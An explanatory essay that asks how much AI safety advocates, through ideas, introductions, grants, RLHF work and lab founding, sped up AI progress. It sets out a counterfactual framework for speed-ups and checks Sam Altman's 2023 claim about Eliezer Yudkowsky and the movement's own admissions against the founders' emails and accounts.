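# How much did AI safety advocates speed up AI? Public admissions, estimates and their credibility

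## Who is said to have sped up AI, and what a speed-up of some months means

The AI safety movement is a loose collection of researchers, writers, funders and organisations whose stated aim is to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI. They worry most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Some of them also helped to start, fund and staff the companies trying to build AGI. Critics, a fair number of them inside the movement, think that it has brought AGI closer as a result. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known claim of this kind in 2023, when he said that one of the movement's founders had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI.

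### The people and the organisations

That founder is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer. He co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to bring about superhuman AI sooner. Within a few years he had decided that such a system would probably be lethal by default, and the institute began working on how to make it safe. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. In 2009 Yudkowsky launched LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI whose regulars call themselves rationalists. Much of the argument over who sped up AI has taken place there.

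Effective altruism is a neighbouring movement with many of the same people. Its members use evidence and some arithmetic to try to work out how to do the most good. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord co-founded it, according to Edge's *Toby Ord*. The movement's largest funder in AI safety has been Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Most of the money it gives away comes from the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

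Three companies matter most. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Altman, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015, and it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and in 2021 founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### The routes

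The oldest way safety advocates are said to have sped up AI is by spreading ideas. People wrote that AGI was possible and would be the most important event in history because they wanted readers to be careful, but some readers tried to build it. Founders also met investors through the movement's events and friendships, and DeepMind's early funding is the usual example. Some advocates gave money directly, as when Open Philanthropy pledged $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

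Staff and techniques are harder to separate. Paul Christiano, one of the movement's best-known researchers, joined OpenAI full time in 2017 and worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the outputs that people rate higher. His essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) says that his colleague Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018 to apply the method to language models, and that this team had to build a lot of infrastructure for running and scaling such models while OpenAI was developing GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT. So the technique came with a group of skilled engineers. In the discussion under the essay, Christiano says the better complaint against his circle is mainly that safety-minded people helped train language models at all, and only secondarily that they worked on RLHF.

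The last route is founding a new company. Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of research and had helped to develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to his host in The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He then built a competitor, Anthropic, on the theory that a careful company at the front would pull its rivals towards safer practice. Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

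The same person can be involved in several of these routes. Amodei was also Christiano's manager, and persuaded him to go straight to feedback from real people instead of a synthetic stand-in. Anyone who estimates each route separately and adds the results will count some work two or three times.

### What a speed-up is

A speed-up is how much earlier a stated milestone arrived, or will arrive, than it would have without some person, group or action. The world without them is called the counterfactual.

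$$\text{speed-up} = T_{\text{counterfactual}} - T_{\text{actual}}$$

People in effective altruism have long measured contributions in time. Carl Shulman, writing for the blog of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, calculated that ending malaria one day sooner would save 2,139 lives, based on the 2009 death toll, and suggested that scientists ask how many seconds they could expect to advance their field. In the argument about AI, "speed-up" usually means a shift of the whole curve of progress to an earlier date. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, calls that an "advancement" and keeps "speed-up" for a permanently faster rate, where people do in 100 years what would have taken them 101.

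An estimate like "effective altruists sped up AI by a year" can't be proved wrong unless it specifies three things. The first is what we imagine removing from history, which could be one person, one grant, RLHF, or the entire movement back to 2000. The second is what would have happened instead. If Christiano hadn't joined OpenAI in 2017, he might have done theory at a university, or he might have joined Google and done roughly the same work there. The third is the milestone that came sooner, which could be a product like ChatGPT, a given level of capabilities (what AI systems can do, as distinct from whether they do what their makers intend), or AGI.

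The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out philosophers' standard rule for filling the second blank, which is to hold history fixed until just before the event, remove the event with the smallest possible change, and let things run from there. This works well for a grant but is hard to apply to a whole movement, because there is no single moment at which to remove a movement, and removing it in 2000 gives everybody else more than two decades to do something different.

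### Causing something without speeding it up

The same article gives the standard example of a cause that makes no difference to the outcome. Two assassins aim at a dictator. One shoots and kills him, and the other lowers his gun when he sees her fire. Her shot caused the death, but if she hadn't fired, the other assassin would have killed him.

Suppose a safety advocate introduces the founders of an AI lab to an investor, whose money arrives on 1 June. A second investor is ready to send the same sum on the same day if the first drops out. The introduction helped to cause the lab, and the founders will be right to say so. But without it the lab would still have opened on 1 June, so the speed-up is zero, at the founding and at every later milestone. If the second investor had needed until 1 September, the speed-up at the founding would have been three months. The founders would give the introduction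 the same credit in both cases. To tell the cases apart, one has to know about the second investor, whom people tend to leave out of the story because he never had to do anything.

The gap is wider when the chain of events is long. David Lewis's 1973 theory of causation, the starting point for most of this literature, counts one event as a cause of another whenever a chain of dependent steps connects them. Some philosophers reject this definition because it lets causation pass along the whole chain. Under it, causation runs from a blog post to a founder's ambition, then to his company, to a rival company and to ChatGPT, so a large share of the people in Silicon Valley probably helped to cause ChatGPT.

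Nobody knows for certain what the second backer would have done, so the expected speed-up is an average over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. One person might think there was a 70% chance that he would have paid three months late, and a 30% chance that he would have backed out and the founders would have needed two more years to find someone else. That person's expected speed-up at the founding is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 24 = 9.3 months. Someone who puts the chance of his backing out at 10% gets 5.1 months. Both would agree that the lab "would probably have found the money soon anyway".

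### The basic formula

Many contributions don't decide whether a lab opens. They make the work go slightly faster for a while. If progress runs a fraction *g* faster for a period *D*, and the rates are equal afterwards, later milestones come forward by

$$\text{speed-up} = g \times D$$

If progress is faster by a fraction *g* for a period *D*, the field makes progress in that period that would otherwise have taken *D*(1 + *g*). It is then *gD* ahead, and it keeps that lead if progress afterwards continues at the same rate as it would have without the speed-up. Progress that runs 4% faster for one year therefore puts the field 0.04 × 365 = 14.6, or about 15, days ahead.

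An 80,000 Hours interview on whether faster science is good uses the same reasoning. If progress is 10% faster for ten years, the world ends up about a year ahead, and a dangerous technology due in year ten appears in year nine. Christiano's guess about his own time at OpenAI uses the same arithmetic, with a speed-up of a few tenths of a percent over about four years coming to a few days.

But "equal afterwards" could mean equal at the same stage of development or equal on the same calendar date. If the pace depends on the stage, as it would if better AI helps people build better AI, then 15 days gained in 2018 are still 15 days in 2026. If the pace depends on the date, for example because factories can ship only so many chips in a given year, then the lead is a fixed amount of progress, which a faster field gets through in less time. With the field moving four times as fast in 2026, the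 15 days would have shrunk to a bit under four. AI progress presumably depends on both.

If a change permanently raises the rate of progress, the lead keeps growing, and somebody could claim a speed-up of decades. Ord doubts that this happens much, because others would usually have made the same change later, so whoever makes it early only makes it happen sooner. His example is agriculture, which people invented independently in at least five parts of the world.

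### Replaceability, pass-through and catch-up

Replaceability is how soon, and how well, someone else would have done the same thing. 80,000 Hours' *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) explains it with a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Her impact is smaller than 100 lives, because another surgeon would likely have had the job. But the piece mostly argues that replaceability matters less than 80,000 Hours had suggested, because when someone turns down a skilled job, the post often stays empty for lack of a suitable substitute. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* adds that in crowded fields, someone else is more likely to do the same thing soon afterwards. AI research has gone from fairly empty to extremely crowded within the period in question.

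In the comments on his essay, Christiano calls replaceability "a huge correction term" and says a better question about ChatGPT's effect on investment is how many dollars it moved forward in time, and how far. He had said that John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and was his main opponent in the comments, replied that Schulman had safety motives too. That objection seems logically right, whatever one thinks of the facts. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at labs with no ties to Christiano's circle, and he wouldn't count Anthropic because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

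Who counts as a replacement depends on whether we imagine removing one person or the whole safety movement. Suppose two safety-minded researchers would each have developed a technique if the other hadn't. Removing one of them causes no delay, but removing the movement removes both, and the technique might then come two years late. Adding up the researchers' separate effects would give zero, even though the movement's effect is two years. Adding can also overstate the total. If a lab needed both its founder and its funder, removing either would cause the whole delay, so the sum would count it twice.

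Pass-through is the share of a speed-up at an early milestone that survives to a later one. It is complete if important discoveries have to come in a fixed order, one a year. In that case, which a contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* describes, making the 2025 discovery in 2024 also brings every later one forward by a year. Pass-through is zero if the lab from the dinner opens three months early but has to wait for a generation of chips that arrives on a fixed date, so that its first large model comes out when it would have anyway. Without an estimate of pass-through, we can infer very little about the timing of AGI from a claim about the founding of DeepMind or OpenAI.

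Catch-up is the faster progress a late starter makes because chips are cheaper and techniques are already known. Suppose that without the movement, serious work would have started 12 months later but then run 20% faster for three years. It would have regained 0.2 × 36 = 7.2 months, leaving a delay of 4.8 months. Christiano relies on catch-up when he argues that holding back RLHF would have gained little time. In his view, people would have underestimated AI for longer, then hurried once they noticed, and spending would have grown faster from a lower starting level. He expects such effects to "claw back most of the benefits" of the delay, but this is a judgement, and he gives no measured rate of catch-up.

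Catch-up is one reason pass-through falls below 100%. In the example, 4.8 of the 12 months remain, a pass-through of 40%. An estimator who subtracts the 7.2 months and then multiplies by 40% deducts catch-up twice.

### How much time is a lot?

In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. He thinks that time could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on making AI do what people intend. So a leading developer considers a year or two very valuable, at least now. Fifteen days is about one twenty-fifth of one year. But a month lost in 2023 and a month lost today may differ a good deal in value, because he thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense when researchers could learn too little from the models of that time.

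It is also very close to Anthropic's own first offer. In his follow-up essay, Amodei promised that after training each model that advances the frontier, the company would wait 14 days before using it for research on improving the capabilities of later models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the number so small that it nearly left him speechless. Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that even a year or two is too short, because getting the risk very low takes many years of slowdown.

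The formula also gives the speed-up needed to bring AI forward by a given amount. A little under eleven years passed between OpenAI's founding and Amodei's September essay. To bring AI forward by one year in that time, with no catch-up, the safety movement would have had to make the whole field run about 9% faster throughout. Bringing it forward by two years would have required about 19%. Ord remarks that advancing all of human progress by a year might take something like the effort of everyone alive, working for a year. AI is a far smaller undertaking, but advancing it by a year would still take roughly a year of the whole field's work.

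## Sam Altman's 2023 statement about Eliezer Yudkowsky, checked claim by claim

On 3 February 2023, nine weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman wrote on Twitter that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (quoted in Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted*, 2023). He added that Yudkowsky had got "many of us interested in AGI" and had helped DeepMind get funded when AGI was "extremely outside the overton window", meaning that people who took it seriously looked like cranks. He also wrote that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai, etc." In a follow-up, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky might someday "deserve the Nobel Peace Prize" for this.

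Altman and Yudkowsky hardly knew each other. In December 2022 Yudkowsky told Altman on Twitter that, as far as he could remember, they had never met. Later in February 2023 Altman posted a selfie with Yudkowsky and the singer Grimes. The writer at Smoking Robot wondered whether the photo was real, and interpreted it as Altman's retort to Yudkowsky, who had just more or less blamed Altman and his peers for humanity's coming extinction. If Yudkowsky's memory was right, any influence he had on Altman in the years around OpenAI's founding came through his writing or other people.

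### How people read it

A Bloomberg newsletter, which survives as a repost in Digital Wala India's *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), compared the post of 3 February to rubbing salt in a wound, because Yudkowsky had spent about twenty years trying to prevent a catastrophe and Altman was publicly telling him that he had hastened it. The newsletter's writer thought the post could be read as trolling. Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't know whether it was, and Altman declined to comment. Others took the post at face value. Alton, in *The end is nigh*, lists it among the signs of Yudkowsky's influence.

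The post also advanced an argument Altman was making in the same weeks, that the safest future is one in which AGI arrives early and then improves slowly. He thought an early arrival would make it easier for developers to coordinate and make a sudden jump in capabilities less likely. Someone who believes this can suggest the peace prize in earnest, because they think bringing AGI forward helped the world. It would also be convenient for OpenAI if one of its harshest critics had influenced its founding.

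These readings are compatible, and the factual claims need checking under any of them, because even a taunt of this kind only hurts if it is partly true.

### "More than anyone else"

Nobody can check the ranking, because Altman doesn't say what he is ranking people by. If he means contributions to the technology, Yudkowsky ranks far below the researchers behind two advances that he had no part in inventing. In 2012, researchers showed that large neural networks could learn to recognise images on ordinary graphics chips. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT.

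The order could change a lot if Altman means how much later AGI would come without each person. Several groups were working towards similar results in 2012 and in 2017, so the inventors may have been fairly replaceable. Someone who changed what a few rich, ambitious people wanted to do might have been harder to replace. Ranking Yudkowsky first is at least not absurd on that measure.

But even if Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to speed up AGI, that doesn't show how much he sped it up. Suppose every scientist would have been replaced so quickly that none of them brought AGI forward by more than three weeks. Altman's sentence would then be literally true if Yudkowsky had brought it forward by four weeks. It would also be true if he had brought it forward by five years and nobody else had done so by more than two years.

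### "Many of us"

Altman doesn't say who "us" is. He presumably includes himself, although he has said he was already drawn to AI as a student. There is slightly more evidence for Elon Musk, since the Bloomberg newsletter credits Yudkowsky with helping to convince him that the risk was serious. But that claim is about Musk's fear of AGI, while Altman's is about interest in it.

The two are hard to separate in practice. Anyone who accepts that AGI could kill everybody has already accepted that people can build it and that it would matter more than any other product. Altman expressed both thoughts in 2015. As Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* points out, people who quote his line about the end of the world usually drop the second half, "in the meantime, there will be great companies created with serious machine learning". A reader of Yudkowsky could easily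 come away with both ideas. This makes the claim plausible, but it is still a general statement about an unnamed group, and checking it would require asking the group's members what else they had been reading.

### DeepMind's first money

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, came across Yudkowsky's ideas about a decade before he started the company. Around 2000 he worked in New York for Ben Goertzel, an AI entrepreneur in the same small circle as Yudkowsky, and in later years he argued about the safety of superhuman AI with people around the institute. Some people in the movement recall that Yudkowsky accidentally persuaded one of DeepMind's founders to work on AGI, but they tend to give no reference. Legg himself has credited his early belief in AGI to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* came out in 1999. So Yudkowsky may have shaped Legg's view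 of the danger without being the reason he wanted to build AGI.

The claim about funding is narrower and better supported. Legg and Demis Hassabis both spoke at the Singularity Summit, the yearly conference of Yudkowsky's institute, in San Francisco in August 2010. Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, was one of the institute's main donors, and by the usual account the two founders met him at a party at his house around the time of the conference. Thiel then became DeepMind's first important investor. Alton writes that Yudkowsky played a role in introducing the founders to their first funder. That could mean that he introduced them in person, or that he had co-founded the organisation whose conference brought everyone to the same city. In either case, the founders reached Thiel through the safety movement.

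New Savanna's *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), dated four days before Altman's post, transcribes an Oxford Union talk in which Thiel recalled what he thought he was funding. He said that when he got involved, around 2003, people in that world expected a good outcome from AI and worried much less about it than about biotechnology or nuclear power. He remembered the institute as "accelerationist", wanting faster progress with the caveat that "we need of course to be a little bit careful". When he met the same people again around 2015, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI as hard, and he felt that the group had turned into an "escapist Burning Man camp". He said it had gone from transhumanism to something Luddite, and he took Yudkowsky's April 2022 post about helping humanity to die with dignity as the final confirmation.

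This account fits badly with the idea that arguments about safety persuaded Thiel to put up money. Thiel says he wanted AI to go faster, which would have been reason enough to fund a start-up that planned to build AGI. He got only the acquaintance from the institute. But hindsight may have coloured his account. By Thiel's date of 2003, Yudkowsky had already begun to change his mind about the danger, and Thiel has since become hostile to the cause. The New Statesman (2025), which confirms that he provided early funding for the institute, quotes him as saying that regulating AI "hastens the antichrist". He therefore has good reason to remember his younger self as a backer of progress whom safety advocates later let down.

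Some accounts from within the AI safety movement say that Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the largest private donors to AI safety, funded DeepMind. Tallinn has corrected this, saying that he took no part in the first round of investment, and that his fund joined the second and third and ended up with about 1% of the company. He isn't a neutral witness, because the correction reduces his own responsibility, but it is specific, and anyone with access to DeepMind's share register could check it.

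His correction matters for the speed-up because a delay was most likely in the first round. Once Thiel had committed, investors unconnected to the movement followed, including Horizons Ventures, the fund of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. By then DeepMind could probably have managed without Tallinn's money, but it is much less clear that it could have managed without Thiel's in 2010. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and successful computer game designer, would have got meetings with other investors, but he was asking for money to build AGI when, as Altman rightly says, hardly anyone respectable talked about it. Without Thiel, the founders might have needed a few more months, or had to call the company something else and build a product first.

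### OpenAI's founding

Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI made public many of the emails OpenAI's founders wrote at the time. According to TechCentral, Musk accused Altman and the company in August 2024 of persuading him to give $38 million to a non-profit that then dropped its mission and became a business. Altman denied this on the witness stand in Oakland in May 2026. The emails are better evidence than a post from 2023 because the founders wrote them without knowing that ChatGPT would exist or that anyone would ask who deserved the credit for it.

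The most important one is Altman's email to Musk of 25 May 2015, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces. Altman writes that he has been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer is "almost definitely not". If it is going to happen anyway, he writes, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He then asks what Musk would think of a Manhattan Project for AI under Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman ran at the time. He hoped to recruit many of the top fifty or so people in the field. A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would earn what they might at a start-up.

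The first step in this reasoning comes from the debate about safety, because a person who saw AI as an ordinary technology wouldn't spend his time on whether to stop it. Altman was already worried earlier in 2015. As Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* recalls, he wrote that year that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". At the end of the two-part essay containing that sentence, Altman thanked several people for reading drafts, including Dario Amodei and Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running Yudkowsky's institute.

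But the decision to start OpenAI depends on two further steps that aren't Yudkowsky's. Altman assumes that nobody can prevent AGI, and he would rather Google didn't build it first. Yudkowsky thinks that AGI built with anything like present methods kills everyone, whoever builds it, so a second laboratory only adds another way for that to happen. Altman used the premise that AGI was possible and dangerous to support a project that Yudkowsky thought was a disaster. The Bloomberg newsletter reports that Yudkowsky cried alone at night after OpenAI's creation. On Astral Codex Ten, a widely read rationalist blog, someone who was in the AI-risk scene at the time recalls that people there did consider founding a lab like OpenAI, "although I think the most careful thinkers were against it".

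A month later Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. Its mission, as The Tech Emails Files quotes it, was "to create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment". He also wrote that safety should be a first-class requirement. The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk* summarises the rest: a small elite team, pay that didn't depend on what the researchers built, and five people in charge, including Altman and Musk. Musk agreed to all of it. Altman suggested Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, as one of the other three people in charge. The plan combines a safety argument, that spreading AI's power widely is safer than letting one company have it, with the ambition to be first. Altman presents the two as a single idea, so it's hard to say how much each contributed.

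By November 2015 the founders were discussing OpenAI's structure, which was a question about money and control. In an email that OpenAI later published to embarrass him, Musk doubted the non-profit form and suggested an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it.

### Musk, Google and DeepMind

Much of the evidence for rivalry comes from Musk, and some of the most quotable lines date from after OpenAI's founding. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes his early 2016 fear that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of the company's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In 2017 his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever reminded him that he was worried that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", and said they shared the worry. In an early 2018 email quoted by Fortune (2024), he wrote that only Tesla could hope to compete with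 Google, and that even Tesla's chance of being a counterweight was small, though not zero.

These emails show why Musk stayed in the race, but they are weaker evidence of why he entered it, since he may have grown more competitive once he had a team of his own. The rivalry was mutual from the beginning. Just before OpenAI's launch in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had joined, to kill the project.

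Musk feared that the wrong person, Hassabis, would control a very powerful AI, while Yudkowsky feared that no one could control it. Both are worries about AGI, and Musk seems to have held both, but only the first gives anyone a reason to start a second company.

If Yudkowsky mattered to the decision, he probably mattered most through Musk. OpenAI (2024) says that the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, so he gave less than a third of the total. His name mattered more than his money. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Altman testified in 2026 that Musk had "a lot of brand value", and that his departure in 2018 had created doubts about whether OpenAI could raise money without him. But Yudkowsky wasn't the only person who had frightened Musk about AI. In 2014 the Oxford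 philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of AI more intelligent than people. Musk and Altman both read it, and both met Bostrom in 2015. Bostrom had drawn on Yudkowsky's work, so some of his influence goes back to Yudkowsky, but it's unclear how much of it would have reached Musk without Yudkowsky.

Thiel's early funding of OpenAI is hard to credit to safety arguments. Fortune (2023) names him and Reid Hoffman, both old associates of Musk's from PayPal, among the people who put in millions to start the lab. But by his own account, Thiel was losing patience with the institute's people in 2015 because they had stopped pushing AI forward, so he can hardly have backed OpenAI out of agreement with them.

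On the other side, the same recollection on Astral Codex Ten suggests that safety-minded money was hard to replace in 2015. Expecting a profit from AI was "kind of crazy" then, and the donors probably thought they would never see their money again. OpenAI's early strategy included asking AI-risk charities for donations. Donors needed some motive other than profit, and fear of AGI was one. But Open Philanthropy's grant came well over a year after the launch, so it can't have influenced the decision to start OpenAI.

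### Being in the same room

When people in the movement are asked why they think it helped create OpenAI, they often mention the conferences and dinners where the future founders met. A sceptic can reply that this shows very little, because rich investors and AI researchers meet at many events, and some of them will start companies together whoever the host is. Even if the key people talked at one of the movement's conferences, OpenAI might still have been founded without the movement.

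The objection is a good one, and it is stronger for OpenAI than for DeepMind. Hassabis and Legg were researchers with an unfashionable plan, and the institute's conference helped them reach an investor who then funded them. Altman and Musk needed no such help in 2015, because they already knew each other and could reach anyone in Silicon Valley. Altman could simply email Musk to suggest a Manhattan Project for AI. The case for OpenAI therefore has to rest on the influence of ideas, which is harder to trace than introductions. Altman's May email is better evidence of that influence than any list of conference guests, because it shows him reasoning from a question the safety movement had been asking to a decision the movement mostly didn't want.

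Altman's testimony is evidence, since he helped make the decision and should know his own reasons. But in February 2023 he had something to gain from presenting OpenAI as inspired by its critics, and The Ringer (2026) reported during the trial that many people who know him, friends as well as enemies, say he can't always be trusted. His explanation also changed. When he wrote privately in 2015 to a man he wanted to recruit, he gave Google as the reason for acting and didn't mention Yudkowsky, whereas his public 2023 post named Yudkowsky and left out Google. Both reasons may have been real, but the post omits that OpenAI began partly as an attempt to beat a competitor.

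Altman was still thinking about competition in October 2022, when he told OpenAI's board in an email that he wanted to release a small model before a rival did. One advantage, he wrote in the email, an exhibit that Willison quotes, was that this "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". He clearly understood that early money can decide which laboratories exist. Four months later he praised Yudkowsky for having helped a new effort get funded.

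### Two decisions and no dates

Altman's post is therefore decent evidence that Yudkowsky influenced Thiel's decision to invest in DeepMind and the founders' decision to start OpenAI. The evidence is stronger for DeepMind, because the influence there was an introduction that other people also describe, although Altman took no part in it himself.

Only one phrase in the statement bears on timing. Altman says AGI was "extremely outside the overton window" when DeepMind needed money, which implies that other investors were scarce and that the founders might have waited a long time for the next one. He says nothing comparable about OpenAI, and by 2015 the situation had changed. Google had bought DeepMind the year before, and large companies were competing for researchers. If Altman and Musk had not started OpenAI that year, someone else might have started a rival to Google fairly soon, though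 perhaps not one that aimed at AGI from the start.

The two decisions aren't independent either. Altman wanted somebody other than Google to build AGI first, and Musk was afraid of Hassabis in particular. If Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get started, he also helped create the rival that OpenAI's founders were reacting to, so any speed-ups from the two companies overlap. But Google had its own large AI laboratory, Google Brain, from 2011, so Altman might have written much the same email without DeepMind. He has never said publicly how much later either company would have started if Yudkowsky hadn't written about AI.

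## What people in the safety movement have said about their own part

Altman was talking about somebody else, but people in the safety movement have also made concessions about their own part. Many say that they or their friends helped to create a lab, a technique or a product. Fewer say they regret it, and hardly anyone estimates how much sooner AI came as a result. One concession doesn't imply another. A donor can regret a grant that didn't speed up AI, and a researcher can believe that his work brought AGI forward by a year and be glad it did.

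### Yudkowsky

The most specific claims about Yudkowsky's influence on DeepMind come from other people. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Thiel for *The Infinity Machine*, his book about the company, gives Legg's recollection of how Yudkowsky introduced the founders to Thiel. Yudkowsky said, more or less, that they were some of the smartest people in AI and were starting a very ambitious company. Mallaby writes that this endorsement meant a lot, because Thiel had known Yudkowsky for about six years and DeepMind was the first company Yudkowsky had recommended to him. Yudkowsky also helped to run the organisation whose conference had brought everyone to the same city. But by Mallaby's account, Luke Nosek, Thiel's partner at the venture firm Founders Fund, then did most to push the first investment through.

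Yudkowsky has been vaguer. He said in an interview, "I did my crying in 2015", which fits Bloomberg's report of his distress after OpenAI's founding. He was expressing despair at what other people had done, without accepting blame for it. When he replied about Altman's post, he said he couldn't know whether it was trolling, and he neither accepted nor disputed the claim. He has also called it a "huge, huge mistake" that alignment research didn't get more money while it was small, weird and unproven, and he thinks no later sum could have repaired the damage. He strongly regrets that this research went unfunded, but that isn't regret for speeding up AI himself.

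His institute's behaviour may be better evidence of what he believed. In 2018 MIRI began keeping its new research private by default because its researchers worried that it could help people build more capable AI. The policy strongly suggests they believed safety research could speed up AI. But it was a precaution about future work, and it doesn't show how much they thought their earlier writing had sped up AI.

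Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, complains in *What just happened?* (2026) that almost all of the field's most influential people, including Yudkowsky, have not published an account of what they got right and wrong. A claim that Yudkowsky has "admitted" to speeding up AI needs a quotation to support it.

### The funders

In an unusually exact correction about his investment in DeepMind, Tallinn acknowledged a 1% stake, but its effect on the pace of AI can't be estimated in weeks or months without some idea of who would have bought the stake instead.

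Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a much larger grant of $30 million, and in exchange the foundation's co-founder Holden Karnofsky got a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed in its write-up of the grant that Amodei and Christiano, both then at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. This was an open admission of a conflict of interest, but it had no bearing on whether the money would bring AGI forward.

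The grant was also a larger share of OpenAI's funding than it must have seemed at the time. The $30 million would have been 3% of the billion dollars in pledges that OpenAI had announced. By OpenAI's own later figures, the non-profit raised only about $135 million in donations, which makes the grant roughly 22%. Ngo blames the foundation for thinking of itself as a marginal contributor when it was a major one. That is a fair criticism of its judgement, but how much the grant sped up AI depends on what OpenAI would have done without it. OpenAI might have cut back, found another donor, or taken commercial investment sooner.

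Karnofsky has written about changing his mind on a different question, whether to take MIRI's warnings about AI seriously. For years he had taken them lightly, largely because nobody with impressive credentials endorsed them. Ngo says Karnofsky and Yudkowsky are among the people who owe the field a retrospective.

### The Lightcone messages

Habryka made one of the broadest concessions, and made it early. His organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, opened an office in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on AI risk and related causes, and estimated that 500 to 600 people used it. Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace decided to close it in March 2023. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023) collects the messages they sent members to explain the decision.

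On 26 January 2023 Habryka wrote that ideas about AI alignment, together with the rationalist and effective altruist communities, had played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that he would feel better about a world in which none of them existed. He was quite uncertain about that, but it did feel to him that "we had a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines".

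The word "counterfactual" makes this a stronger claim than it may look, because it means that without his friends AGI would be further off. Habryka put no number on it, and "quite large" could mean one year or ten. (People did argue over figures in the comments once the messages were public.)

Most of his reasons are in a list he had written in October 2022. One is that people who talked about the dangers of AGI had hoped to make others more hesitant to race towards it, but had mainly got them excited about it. Another is that people worried about AGI had been responsible for "a very substantial fraction" of the progress towards it, which suggested to him that their effect was large.

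This last inference depends on how replaceable those people were. Habryka thought that people who think about AGI all day are much better than the average AI researcher at making progress towards it, so their replacements would have been slower. He thought it somewhat less likely that the movement just attracts clever people who are open to strange ideas and would have been good at AI anyway. If it does, some of them would probably have gone into AI research without ever hearing of Yudkowsky, and the speed-up is smaller than their share of the work suggests.

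The list is more credible because of its date. In October 2022 Habryka expected RLHF to lead to new products that would bring a lot of money into AI research. ChatGPT came out the following month and did so, although people still disagree about how much RLHF contributed. He also wrote the list before the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of effective altruism's biggest donors. The January message is harder to separate from that scandal. In it he wrote that he could barely distinguish the moral character of Anthropic's leaders from that of FTX's, and that if you couldn't trust Anthropic's leaders, the company was just another competitor in an arms race.

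His regret was partly about other things. He worried that much of his recent work had been bad for the world, but his main example was that he had made LessWrong more respectable and so perhaps narrowed what people felt able to say there. He also suspected that some of his gloom was ordinary resentment that his social circle had become more professional. Lightcone later opened a conference venue. When a reader asked in 2025 what had changed, the answer was that the team still believed in physical meeting places but had come to regret investing in that community.

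Pace conceded less. Many of his reasons were about running an office, including the travel between two sites and members who didn't invest much in one another. But he also complained that the community's resources had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which he thought was built on the values he cared about. He was especially irritated that people kept framing the debate as Christiano against Yudkowsky when Amodei was taking orders of magnitude more money and talent than anyone else, had barely explained his views, and seemed to Pace disastrously optimistic. Pace didn't say what would have happened to the two companies without the community's resources.

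### Ngo's history of the field

Ngo's series of posts, begun in August 2026, is far more detailed. He joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, so he knew many of the people he writes about. He describes the field's plan as advancing alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) faster than capabilities. In *What just happened?* he argues that the researchers who justified their work this way mostly did the reverse.

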